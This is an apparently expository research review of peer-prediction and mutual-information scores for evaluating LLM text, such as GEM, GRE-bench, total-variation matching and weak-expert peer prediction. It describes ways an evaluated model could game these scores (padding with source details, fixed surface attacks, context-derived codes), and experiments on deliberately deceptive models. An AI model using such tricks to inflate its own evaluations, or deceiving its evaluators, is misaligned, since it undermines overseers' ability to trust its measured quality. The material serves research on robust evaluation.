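In theory, more accurate probabilities should make the measure better. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1 8B on reviews of 1,000 other ICLR papers should have made its predictions more accurate, yet GEM became less sensitive. The drop in score shrank from 0.401 to 0.155 for half-deleted reviews, and from 0.191 to 0.043, too small to distinguish from zero, for reviews made up from the abstract. GEM-S scores for the made-up reviews still fell by 0.355. One possible explanation is that an evaluator without this training picks up the format, a list of rewritten judgments, from whatever review it is given. Part of a review's score before fine-tuning would then come from showing the evaluator that format, which half a review does less well.

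### GRE-bench: ranking models by the reviews they write

The Generating Review Evaluation Benchmark, or GRE-bench, uses GEM to score models. Each model reads the same 300 papers, without appendices or references, and writes a review of each with a summary, at least four strengths, at least four weaknesses, and questions. A model's score is the average GEM of its reviews against human reviews, with the probabilities computed by the larger Llama-3.1 70B.

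Xu and colleagues added a stricter version of GEM-S in which the synopsis contains the reviewed paper's abstract and a list of the strengths and weaknesses its authors state. Under this version, a model earns points only for information beyond what the authors admit or claim. The table shows eight of the twenty models.

| Model | GEM | GEM-S, abstract | GEM-S, abstract and authors' own points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
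| Claude 3 Opus | 25.77 | 11.52 | 5.89 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 24.11 | 9.53 | 4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.76 | 9.61 | 4.47 |
| GPT-4o | 20.08 | 7.62 | 2.82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.28 | 6.31 | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.28 | 7.23 | 1.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.31 | 5.25 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Pro | 14.73 | 4.09 | −0.26 |

Most of the information that the models' reviews share with human reviews could be copied from the paper. Under the strictest version, Claude 3 Opus kept less than a quarter of its score, and GPT-4o kept about a seventh. Several large models beat the average human reviewer on GEM and on GEM-S with the abstract, but human reviewers scored highest when the synopsis included the authors' own points. Xu and colleagues suggest that people save effort by leaving out points the authors have already made, while strong models list them.

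Within most families, larger models scored higher, which Xu and colleagues take as further evidence that the measure works. But GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, both scored below the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on plain GEM. GRE-bench scores also correlated only weakly to moderately (0.37 to 0.43) with scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. A model gets no credit for finding a subtle error that no human reviewer noticed, so the benchmark may undervalue the models whose reviews would be most useful.

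#### How far off are the probabilities?

True mutual information depends only on the reviews, not on which language model estimates it. But GPT-4o's average GEM score was 20.1 with Llama-3.1 70B as the evaluator and 48.0 with the 8B model. Much of this difference may come from log P(y), the evaluator's prediction of the peer's review without reading the candidate's. An error in that term shifts every candidate's score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking.

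But the gaps between contestants also differ between evaluators. Claude 3 Opus led GPT-4o by 5.7 points with the larger evaluator and 12.9 with the smaller. The term log P(y) cancels out of these gaps, so the 7.2-point difference must come from errors in predicting the peer's review after reading the contestant's. At least one evaluator must have an average error of about 3.6 points or more on one of the two models' reviews, which is a lower limit on ε for that evaluator. With either evaluator, more than half of the twenty models fall within a range of 3.6 points, so the proposition can't justify the finer distinctions in at least one of the two rankings.

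The rankings were nearly the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93, so the errors seem to affect the models similarly. This is an empirical finding that the theory doesn't predict. Xu and colleagues also checked whether the estimates satisfy P(x)P(y | x) = P(y)P(x | y), as probabilities must. Over 5,328 pairs of reviews, the two products had a correlation of 0.943. The check is weaker than it looks, because long reviews get low probabilities whichever product is used, so length alone would produce a high correlation.

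#### Old models and new papers

The models tested date from 2023 to January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, so these scores don't measure the models in use in late 2026. Xu and colleagues propose rerunning the benchmark on the new papers and reviews that appear each year, which a model cannot have seen in training. The published run lacked this protection because the ICLR 2023 reviews were already public when developers were training many of the models.

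Newer reviews pose a different problem if reviewers wrote them with a language model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that GEM needs some original human information in the peers' reviews. If every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, GEM could give GPT-4o's reviews the highest score because they would match other GPT-4o text. In a tournament where all the reviewers are models, rewriting their reviews wouldn't remove the opinions and mistakes they share.

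### Scoring text against a trusted reference

Sometimes a trustworthy review is available as ground truth. For example, students' reviews of homework can be compared with the course instructor's if the instructor reviewed some of the same work. *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) applies proper scoring rules to text in this setting.

The method obtains the forecast and the outcome by asking ChatGPT simple questions. The model summarises the texts into points, then judges whether a text supports each point, refutes it or leaves it open. The questions don't depend on the subject, so the same ones work for a course on algorithms or history. The model needs only reading comprehension, because it never has to decide whether the homework is correct.

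In a simple version, the quadratic rule can turn such answers into a score. Suppose 30% of the proofs in a class have a faulty first step. A student who calls the step faulty counts as forecasting 100%, one who calls it sound counts as forecasting 0%, and one who doesn't mention it counts as forecasting the class average of 30%.

| Student's review | Score if the instructor finds a fault | Score if the instructor finds none | Average for a student with no opinion |
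| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says the step is faulty | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Says the step is sound | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

A student with no opinion does best by staying silent, and naming the fault raises the expected score only if the student is at least 65% sure of it. Stock phrases about every part of a proof would therefore lower the expected score, whereas an LLM judge may reward them for seeming thorough.

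Wu and Hartline tested their scores on peer reviews from a peer-grading dataset and compared them with the marks instructors had given the same reviews by hand. The honesty guarantee doesn't require other students to be honest, but it does require ChatGPT to read both texts correctly. The scoring method also treats the instructor's review as the truth, so a student who finds a real error that the instructor overlooked gains nothing by reporting it, and loses points if the instructor called the step sound.

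## Which measures of shared information are hardest to game?

Shannon's mutual information, the quantity behind GEM, belongs to a family of measures called f-mutual information, all of which obey the data-processing inequality. In theory, a judge rewarded according to any of them would gain nothing by distorting its report. But some are harder to estimate accurately from real text than others, and a model under evaluation can exploit the errors in an estimate.

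Every measure in the family starts from the ratio r = P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)), which is how often the two judges give the pair of reports x and y, divided by how often they would if their reports were unrelated. For the two judges who say yes and no equally often and agree 80% of the time, the ratio is 1.6 when their verdicts match and 0.4 when they differ.

The designer then picks a convex function f (one whose graph never bends downwards) with f(1) = 0, and averages f(r) over independently drawn pairs of reports. Unrelated reports always have a ratio of 1, so they score zero. Setting f(r) = r log r gives Shannon's measure, while f(r) = ½|r − 1| gives total-variation mutual information, or total variation for short. The two judges' ratios always differ from 1 by 0.6, so their total variation is 0.30.

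| What the first judge does | Shannon information (bits) | Total variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports honestly | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Reverses one verdict in ten at random | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Reverses every verdict | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Always says "yes" | 0 | 0 |

For yes-or-no verdicts, total variation equals twice the absolute value of Kong's determinant. It also equals Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward when the judges' signals are positively correlated. In the example with rare flaws, both calculations give 0.088. Total variation's advantages over Shannon's measure appear with written text.

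### Why a bounded measure is easier to estimate

Suppose two reviewers read the same paper, drawn at random from M papers, and each writes down only its submission number. The Shannon information between their reports is log₂ M, which is 4 bits for 16 papers and 10 bits for 1,024, and it grows without limit as M increases. The total variation is 1 − 1/M, which is 0.94 for 16 papers and 0.999 for 1,024, and it never exceeds 1. Shannon information can even be infinite for continuous quantities, which is why *Investigation of Alternative Measures for Mutual Information* (Kuskonmaz, Gundersen and Wisniewski, 2022) compares it with total variation and other substitutes.

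A large amount of Shannon information is also very hard to prove from samples. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) considered any method that uses N pairs to compute a lower bound on the true information, valid with 99% confidence whatever the underlying probabilities. They proved that this bound will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With 300 pairs, the limit is about 16 nats. Certifying 100 nats would take roughly 4 × 10²⁰ pairs.

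The reason is that rare texts hardly ever repeat. A sample of N reviews with no repeats could come from an unlimited variety of reviews or from a pool of a few times N² reviews, and the evaluator can't tell which from the sample alone. GEM's top score on 300 papers was about 26, well above the ceiling. This is possible because GEM offers no such guarantee and instead relies on the language model's probabilities being right.

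*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) extended the theorem to the whole family. For 300 pairs and a 5% allowance for unlucky samples, the most an evaluator can certify is about 15 units for Shannon information and above 0.999999 for total variation. The total variation figure is nearly the whole scale, so the obstacle disappears for that measure. Protection against gaming comes from the data-processing inequality, not from the theorem by itself, and it covers only agents that rework their own responses without seeing their peers' or adding information from the source.

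### A test anyone can run

Total variation can be interpreted as a guessing game. A critic, here a language model, sees two responses and decides whether they concern the same source, such as the same paper. Half the time they do, and otherwise the evaluator has shuffled the responses so that they concern different sources.

Suppose the critic labels 80% of true pairs and 30% of shuffled pairs "same". Its score is the difference, 0.5. A critic that always answers "same" gets 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that tosses a coin. Total variation is the highest score any critic could achieve, and the best critic answers "same" exactly when r is above 1. A weaker critic's expected score therefore underestimates total variation.

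The critic only has to judge whether r is above 1, not by how much. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (Robertson, 2025) shows that total variation is the only member of the family, apart from rescaled copies, whose best critic can be a bounded yes-or-no rule of this kind. Unlike GEM, the test doesn't need token probabilities, which some commercial models don't expose. It also needs few samples. With 200 pairs of each kind, the standard error of the 0.5 estimate is about 0.04, however many texts the responders could have written.

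### Thirty ways of doing the same task

Robertson and Koyejo tried the test on ten datasets: two of German–English translations, seven of summaries and one of reviews of 100 ICLR papers. For each dataset, they created up to 30 agents by giving GPT-4o-mini different instructions. Good-faith agents did the task faithfully or in an unusual style, such as poetry or bureaucratic prose. Problematic agents distorted the content or made little effort. One strategic summariser hinted at conspiracies that weren't in the article, and one strategic reviewer described a different method from the one in the paper.

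GPT-4o-mini also served as the critic and, for comparison, as an LLM judge that chose the better of two responses, with or without the source text. Llama 3.3 70B supplied token probabilities for GPPM and for a Shannon score similar to GEM's. The table shows how many standard deviations separated good-faith agents from problematic ones on each score. A negative figure means the problematic agents scored higher.

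| Dataset | Total variation | Shannon | GPPM | Judge with source | Judge without source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMT14 (translation) | 3.32 | 1.61 | 0.70 | 2.53 | 0.24 |
| Opus Books (translation) | 3.08 | 2.66 | 0.73 | 3.50 | −0.62 |
| PubMed (summaries) | 6.53 | 2.01 | 3.18 | 8.14 | 3.25 |
| Reddit TIFU (summaries) | 7.23 | 2.52 | 3.76 | 2.70 | 0.05 |
| ICLR (reviews) | 1.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.26 | −1.69 |
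| Average of all ten | 5.31 | 1.97 | 2.42 | 3.51 | 0.29 |

The same model was far better at matching responses than at judging them without the source. When it had the source, judging scored higher than matching on Opus Books and PubMed. Judging with the source also scored higher when Llama 3.3 70B was both critic and judge, by 4.74 to 1.85 on Opus Books and 9.68 to 6.71 on PubMed.

These separations look so large because they compare averages over many agents. A harder test is how often two faithful responses get a higher matching score than a faithful response paired with a problematic one. With total variation, this happened 73% of the time on average, compared with 66% for the judge with the source and 50% for guessing. On the ICLR reviews, total variation's rate was only 54%. Averaging over all the papers doesn't help much there. In Robertson's follow-up, a reviewer's average score separated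 faithful from problematic reviewers 65% of the time on ICLR, compared with 97% on PubMed.

#### Invented conspiracies and vague reviews

Average scores for particular agents show where each method went wrong.

| Response | Total variation | Judge with source | Judge without source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News: human summary | 0.636 | 0.234 | 0.117 |
| News: faithful | 0.702 | 0.876 | 0.832 |
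| News: invented conspiracy | 0.623 | 0.703 | 0.777 |
| Review: human | 0.818 | 0.436 | 0.383 |
| Review: faithful | 0.901 | 0.698 | 0.909 |
| Review: misdescribed method | 0.758 | 0.615 | 0.913 |
| Review: low effort | 0.894 | 0.539 | 0.777 |

The judge scored summaries with invented conspiracies much higher than human-written ones, even when it could read the article. Length may partly explain the gap, since the human summaries averaged 43 words and the faithful machine summaries averaged 106. When the judge couldn't read the paper under review, it scored faithful reviews no higher than reviews that misdescribed the method.

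The matching test detected the misdescribed method but barely distinguished low-effort reviews from faithful ones, and it ranked both above the human reviews. A two-sentence review can still be enough to identify its paper, which is all the critic has to do. The human reviews may have scored lower because GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly all the texts they had to match.

#### Four fixed attacks

Robertson and Koyejo also altered the surface of the Reddit summaries in four ways. They changed the case of every fifth character, replaced the formatting with tags, appended a fixed string, or inserted short codes derived from the context. Total variation still ranked pairs correctly 71% to 76% of the time, down from 77%. The Shannon score fell to between 55% and 62%, and the judge without the source stayed close to chance.

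The attacks raised the total-variation scores by 0.03 to 0.11. Part of this increase may be legitimate under the theory, because a code derived from the context helps show that two summaries share a source. Such a code adds information as total variation measures it, even though a reader learns nothing from it.

### Twelve designs for a score

Robertson and Koyejo's test differs from GEM in so many ways that comparing the two can't show which difference matters. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates four design choices: the measure, how it is estimated, the unit of text, and what the language model supplies. (Three of the paper's five authors also worked on GEM.) Direct estimation calculates the score from an estimate of r. Variational estimation compares a critic's outputs on matched and mismatched pairs.

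| Score | Measure | Estimation | Unit of text | Supplied by the language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEM | Shannon | Direct | Token | Token probabilities |
| GPPM, a version without token probabilities | Shannon | Direct | Statement | Rating of support |
| Same-source test | Total variation | Variational | Whole report | Yes-or-no verdict |
| New score | Total variation | Variational | Statement | Yes-or-no verdict |

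The new score is computed by splitting the reference text, such as a peer's review, into single claims and asking the critic whether the candidate's text supports each one. The score is the share of claims supported minus the share supported in references for other tasks. If a review supports 6 of the 8 claims in a peer's review of the same paper and 10% of the claims in reviews of other papers, it scores 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. A stock complaint about too few experiments gains little, because it also supports claims in reviews of other papers.

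There are twelve designs, from two measures, two ways of estimating them, and three workable combinations of the other choices. Xu and colleagues compared them all with human ratings on four datasets: two of students' peer reviews, the news summaries in SummEval, and the medical answers in MedAESQA.

The sweep shows how a sound measure can produce a bad score. Direct estimates of total variation from a model's support ratings correlated negatively with human ratings in seven of eight cases. One formula for this estimate scores a matched pair by ½|1 − 1/r|, where r is the support rating, from 1/8 to 8. A candidate that strongly supports the reference (r = 8) gets 0.44, and one that seems to contradict it (r = 1/8) gets 3.5. If the probabilities were correct, such contradictory pairs would be rare and the average would still come out right, but the formula can reward the wrong response when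 it is used to grade a single answer.

#### Agreement with people and resistance to tricks

Xu and colleagues tested only three designs on degraded and manipulated texts, because running every design would have cost too much. They chose the three mainly for their agreement with human ratings. Degradations removed or corrupted content, such as by deleting every other sentence, so the score should drop significantly. Manipulations rephrased a text, padded it or shifted its opinions, so the score should not rise significantly. The first four numeric columns give correlations with human ratings.

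| Score | Student reviews, set 1 | Student reviews, set 2 | SummEval | MedAESQA | Degradations missed, of 37 | Manipulations rewarded, of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEM | 0.460 | 0.475 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 5 | 7 |
| Same-source test | 0.286 | 0.042 | 0.140 | 0.110 | 15 | 0 |
| New statement score | 0.201 | 0.468 | 0.208 | 0.228 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.400 | 0.315 | 5 | 20 |
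| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.512 | 0.622 | 0.450 | 0.301 | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.539 | 0.631 | 0.477 | 0.256 | 5 | 19 |

The judges agreed best with people but rewarded most of the manipulations. Claude Haiku 4.5 also served as the critic in both total-variation scores and rewarded none of them there, so the difference came from how the model was asked, not which model was used.

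However, a score could get a perfect record on manipulations by giving every text the same grade. The same-source test had a similar weakness, because it responded too little to lost content. On ICLR 2026 reviews, swapping in a review of another paper lowered its score by 9 standard deviations, but deleting half the sentences lowered it by only 0.2. Shortening medical answers to about a tenth of their length raised it. The statement score's perfect record is more informative because it also caught 34 of the 37 degradations.

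One of the degradations may not always have made the text worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote each text from limited context, and the LLM judges often preferred the result. For medical answers, that context was only the question, which is all that someone answering it normally gets. The new answer may have been better than the original, in which case the judges were right to prefer it.

The results favour the statement score as a whole over GEM, but they don't show that total variation resists manipulation better than Shannon information, because the two scores differ in all four design choices and GEM's probabilities came from a much smaller model, Llama-3.1 8B. A closer comparison would have been the statement version of GPPM, which applies Shannon's measure to the same claims with the same critic model. That version was not tested for manipulation, though it agreed with human ratings less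 well than the statement score did on three of the four datasets.

### Gaming the estimate

By the data-processing inequality, manipulating a text can't raise the true information, but the evaluator rewards an estimate of that information, which manipulation may raise. Xu and colleagues show that if the expected score is within ε of the true information for the honest text and for every manipulated version, manipulation can raise the expected score by at most 2ε.

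With ε = 0.05, an honest review might contain 0.50 of true information and score 0.45, while a distorted version might contain 0.44 and score 0.49. The distortion would raise the score even though it destroys information. Only a manipulation that destroys more than 0.10 is certain to lower the score. The guarantee is therefore useful only if ε is small for every manipulation a model might try, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ε may be large for texts unlike those the critic usually sees.

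The total-variation critic has a tighter bound on gaming because its expected score can't exceed the true information. If an honest review contains 0.70 and a mediocre critic scores it at 0.50, reworking the review can raise its expected score by at most 0.20. This holds even if the critic is easily fooled, as long as it applies the same rule to matched and mismatched pairs. A review that makes the critic answer "same" every time scores zero, because the critic also answers "same" on the mismatched pairs.

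Small errors matter more when a developer optimises for the score. Suppose a developer generates 100 equally informative responses, the score has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring response. That response's score will be about 0.125 too high on average. Choosing by the score also breaks a condition of the inequality, because the score depends on the peer's response. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same weakness in ordinary reward models that are accurate only on typical responses, and proposes lowering the reward for unusual ones.

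Both studies fixed all their manipulations in advance. Training can go further, because it changes which responses a model writes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a model trained on an estimated reward may move towards outputs that were rare or absent in the data used to estimate that reward. Xu and colleagues propose adding an adversary that searches for whatever raises the score, which would be a much harder test than rephrasing or padding.

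Such an adversary might not need to fool the critic. Robertson and Koyejo point out that an agent could pack its response with details from the source, useful or not, to make it easier to match. A review that listed a paper's datasets, theorem names and equation numbers, without any criticism, might be matched in 95% of true pairs and 5% of shuffled ones, for a score of 0.90. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the reviewer went back to the paper for the extra details. The review would score well even if total variation were estimated perfectly.

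## Can weak models evaluate and train stronger ones through peer prediction?

Developers can't rely on an LLM judge to find errors in a model stronger than the judge, because the judge may not be able to tell a correct proof from a convincing false one. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu et al., ICLR 2026) instead has the weak model predict one strong model's answer, with and without first reading a second strong model's answer. The second strong model's score is how much its answer improves the prediction.

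In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle that asks how many turns a circle of radius 1 makes when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, although the obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii. The puzzle appeared in the SAT in 1982, and the test's own answer was wrong. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that others will say 3, but someone who believes it is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4. An organiser who can't solve the puzzle could therefore ask people to predict one another's answers and trust the best predictors.

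This doesn't work with liars, who can predict the others' answers honestly and still give a false answer. The solution in the slides is to have participants give only their own answers, while a third party turns each one into a prediction of the others' answers.

### Sources, targets and experts

The third party is called the expert, although it may be far weaker than the participants. In each round, one participant is the source, whose answer earns a score, and another is the target, whose answer the expert predicts. Every participant takes both roles with every other participant.

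The expert's prompt contains three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question and the source's answer. As in GEM, the source's score is how much its answer raises the log-probability of the target's answer. The baseline here is a prompt that leaves out everything from the source. The target gets no score, but a participant can't choose to answer less carefully as the target because it doesn't know which role it has.

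Suppose three models answer the circle puzzle:

- Model A answers "4, because the small circle's centre travels around a circle of radius 4."
- Model B answers "4, one more than the ratio of the radii."
- Model C, which has instructions to deceive, answers "3, because the large circumference is three times the small one."

With invented log-probabilities, the expert's predictions might look like this:

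| Target | No source | After reading A | After reading B | After reading C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's answer | −30 | | −25 | −28 |
| B's answer | −24 | −19 | | −23 |
| C's answer | −12 | −10 | −11 | |

Model A's answer improves the prediction of B's answer by 5 and of C's answer by 2, so A scores 7. B scores 5 + 1 = 6, and C scores 2 + 1 = 3. These scores don't require the expert to work out how many turns the circle makes. For training, the developer would pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, here A's with C's, and teach a model to prefer the first.

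(The printed algorithm also lets each participant be its own target, though the proofs leave these pairs out. Including them would reward long or unusual answers, because any answer is a great help in predicting itself.)

The method can also reward the expert with the sum of the log-probabilities it gives with and without the source. This is the logarithmic scoring rule, so the expert does best by stating its true probabilities. Qiu and colleagues didn't use this reward in their experiments. They used unmodified small models, reasoning that weaker models tend not to be deceptive.

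#### The score has no preference for the better informed

In the example, A's answer helps the expert predict B's exactly as much as B's helps it predict A's. This is true for any expert with consistent probabilities, because both gains equal the logarithm of P(A, B) / (P(A) × P(B)). The intuition from the puzzle therefore doesn't apply to the score. Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed source can help the expert predict a less informed target, but not the reverse. That may be true of the final prediction's accuracy, but the score measures the gain over the prediction made without the source, which is the same in both directions.

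With only two participants, a consistent expert would give both the same score on every question, even if one were honest and the other lying. With three or more, scores differ because some participants share more information with the rest of the group. In the example, A and B score higher than C because they share more information with each other than either does with C.

### What the theorems guarantee

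The first theorem states that if all participants and experts share a prior, everyone being honest is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher expected payoff.

The common prior ensures that, after reading an honest answer, the expert has the same beliefs about the target as the source does, so no lie could improve the expert's prediction on average. Without a common prior, a tailored lie could improve it. For example, if the source knows that the target always gets a certain trick question wrong, and the expert doesn't know this, the source may help the expert more by giving the target's wrong answer than by giving the right one.

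The claim that the honest equilibrium has the highest payoff follows from applying the data-processing inequality to both the source's and the target's answers. Honesty can still tie with other equilibria, such as the consistent relabelling of answers described earlier. The theorem also states that every agent, including the experts, receives its highest payoff under honesty, but the proof covers only participants. If every participant always gave the same answer, an expert could predict it with certainty and receive the maximum reward of zero, whereas its reward is negative when answers are honest and varied. An expert that could influence the participants would therefore have an incentive to encourage uniform answers.

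#### When beliefs differ

The second theorem replaces the common prior with a large and varied pool of participants and experts, each with a prior drawn independently from the same population of priors. If the pool is large enough, honesty is probably an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by lying while everyone else is honest. A lie tailored to one expert's unusual beliefs gains little because that expert's probabilities are averaged with those of many others.

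The theorem requires the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

16 × (I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |𝒜|/δ)

Here I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can be associated with another's, and L₀ limits how far two agents can disagree about the probability of an answer. |𝒜| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

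To satisfy these limits, Qiu and colleagues suggest a multiple-choice question with four options, each of which every agent considers at least 1% likely. If this also holds after an agent has seen another's answer, I₀ and L₀ are each at most log 97, or about 4.6. For an ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula asks for about 7,500 participants and 7,500 experts. For free text of up to about a thousand characters, the logarithm grows from about 5 to about 5,000, which raises both numbers above seven million even if I₀ and L₀ stay the same. (The proof mentions a version of the condition with ε² in place of ε, which would raise the requirement for multiple choice more than tenfold.)

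The experiments used between two and six participants, often with a single expert, which is too few for the theorem to guarantee anything. Weak experts also fall outside the assumptions of both theorems. The first requires experts to share the participants' prior, the second requires experts' and participants' priors to come from the same population, and both require experts to update their beliefs correctly. There is little reason to think that a model with 135 million parameters meets any of these requirements when given the output of a much larger one, so whether weak experts work has to be tested experimentally.

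### Retraining a model that had learned to deceive

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues combined seven question sets, including MATH, MMLU and ARC, into 37,079 questions in 85 domains. They rewrote multiple-choice questions to require free-form answers, and used the answer key only to measure accuracy afterwards. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions, and one of them was instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about a sixtieth the size of each Llama model.

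The researchers damaged a model by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it using direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 120,000 pairs of answers, each containing one with a high peer-prediction score and one with a low score. DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. For comparison, they also built pairs from the grades of an LLM judge, either SmolLM-135M or the much larger Mistral-7B.

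The undamaged model's accuracy was 50.80%. The table gives the results for three amounts of deceptive training.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy after damage | Accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 43.10% | 47.91% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 37.45% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.24% | 43.23% | 54% |

The abstract slightly overstates the result when it says training recovered most of the drop, since two of the three figures are close to half. More impressively, training on pairs chosen with the 135M expert recovered more of the drop than training on pairs chosen by either judge, including one about fifty times the expert's size.

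Part of the repair may have come from having good answers to train on. Three of the four participants were honest, undamaged copies of the model under repair, so many of the preferred answers showed what the original model would have said. This can't explain why peer prediction did better than the judges, who chose from the same kind of answers. But the result may not extend fully to a model for which no honest copies exist.

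The researchers read the result as evidence that the score withstands optimisation. The test was undemanding, because the participants wrote their answers before the training began. The model being repaired could learn to prefer some of these answers, but it couldn't try new ones and discover which tricks raised the score. The experiment also didn't approach the equilibrium in the theorems, where every role adapts to the others. The slides list training all three roles together as future work.

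### Telling honest answers from deceptive ones

A developer may also want to score models that have never trained on the peer-prediction reward. Qiu and colleagues had some reason to expect this to work. Training ordinary Llama models on the reward hardly changed them, which suggested that such models already behaved in much the way it rewards.

To test whether the scores track quality, they used Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as participants and Mistral-7B as the expert. Larger models tended to score higher. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.50 overall, 0.66 in science and mathematics, and 0.33 elsewhere. It was about 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. (The paper describes these correlations as covering 123 scientific and 132 other domains. The total of 255 is three times 85, so each "domain"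 is probably one model's result in one domain.)

The tests of deception used smaller participants. All the participants in a test were copies of one model, either Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-27B. Some copies were prompted to answer honestly and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. A filter removed any admission that an answer was false. The experts and judges had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters.

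The researchers measured success with logistic regression, which fits a curve that converts a score into a probability that the answer is honest. They calculated the cross-entropy loss, which is the average penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, guessing 50% every time gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A lower loss means the scores separate honest answers from deceptive ones.

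LLM judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, presumably because the judges graded convincing lies higher than honest answers. Peer prediction improved as the size gap between the expert and the participants grew, which Qiu and colleagues call inverse scaling. It still worked when participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert. At the largest gaps, peer prediction with the 135M expert beat a 7B judge.

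Combining several experts also usually scored better than using the best single expert in the group, provided that the small ones counted for more. Weights inversely proportional to size, which give a 135M expert about 52 times the weight of a 7B one, improved the scores most. With other weights, adding experts could make the result worse.

Peer prediction takes more compute than a simple judge. Scoring about 37,000 questions with two 8B participants and a 7B expert took 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, while a 7B judge grading a single 8B model took 10 to 30 hours. The number of ordered pairs of source and target also grows quickly, from two with two participants to the 132 that the twelve models in Margalit and colleagues' tournament would form.

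#### Results for single answers

The results in the appendix are less favourable. One test measured how well scores for individual answers predicted whether those answers were correct. The participants were three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives Pearson correlations.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
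| 135M | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 0.5B | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 3B | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7B | −0.160 | 0.238 |

Peer prediction was better with the two small experts, but with the 7B expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The 7B judge had the highest correlation in the table. A developer who can use a judge about as strong as the participants would do better to have it judge the answers directly.

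Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to a statistical artefact of comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label, but this can explain only a small part of the shortfall. If the scores followed a bell curve and perfectly separated the correct half of the answers from the wrong half, the correlation would still be about 0.80.

Another test measured how often an honest copy of a model scored higher than a deceptive copy paired with it, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

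| Expert | Mistral-7B participants | Qwen2.5-7B participants | Qwen2.5-3B participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 67% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70% | 44% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 80% | 76% |

An expert's size predicts little about how well it performs here. Qwen2.5-7B did about as well as models a fraction of its size, while Mistral-7B did much worse, and the 3B expert favoured the liar in one case. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best. This is sensible, but it again requires a small amount of ground truth.

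A consistent expert would score two participants equally, so the success in this table must come from inconsistency in the expert's probabilities or from the different examples in the two prompts. For example, if the deceptive answers were longer, the honest source had more words to help predict and might have scored higher for that reason alone. Reporting the average length of both kinds of answer would be a simple way to check this.

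### Why would a weaker expert do better?

Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who hears an informant's testimony. A juror who can work out the answer alone learns little from the testimony, but a weaker juror has to rely on it. As the juror gets weaker, an honest informant helps more and a dishonest one does more damage, so the gap between their scores widens.

A strong expert can give a high score for a shared mistake and almost nothing for a shared correct answer, which may explain the negative correlations. Suppose the expert gives the right answer a probability of 90% before reading anything, and 98% after reading a source that gives the same answer. The source gains only log(0.98/0.90), or 0.09. If two participants make the same rare mistake and the expert's probability for it rises from 3% to 60%, the source gains log 20, or 3.0. With a weak expert that starts at 25% for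 either answer and rises to 75%, the source gains 1.1 in both cases.

If this explanation is right, the expert's prior knowledge of the question is what matters, and its size is only a rough guide to that knowledge. A weak expert would also lose its advantage on easy questions. There should be a limit to how weak a useful expert can be, since one that can't follow the answers learns nothing from them. Consistent with this, the 0.5B expert did better than the 135M one in the test of correctness. GEM's loss of sensitivity after its evaluator was fine-tuned may be related.

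The weak expert might instead respond to shared wording. The answers included the models' reasoning, which makes up most of the text and so most of the score. Copies of one model that follow the same honest prompt probably write in a similar way, and the described procedure has no equivalent of GEM's rewriting step. (The paper puts typical answers at 300 to 1,000 words but also gives a limit of 512 tokens, which is under 400 words of ordinary English.)

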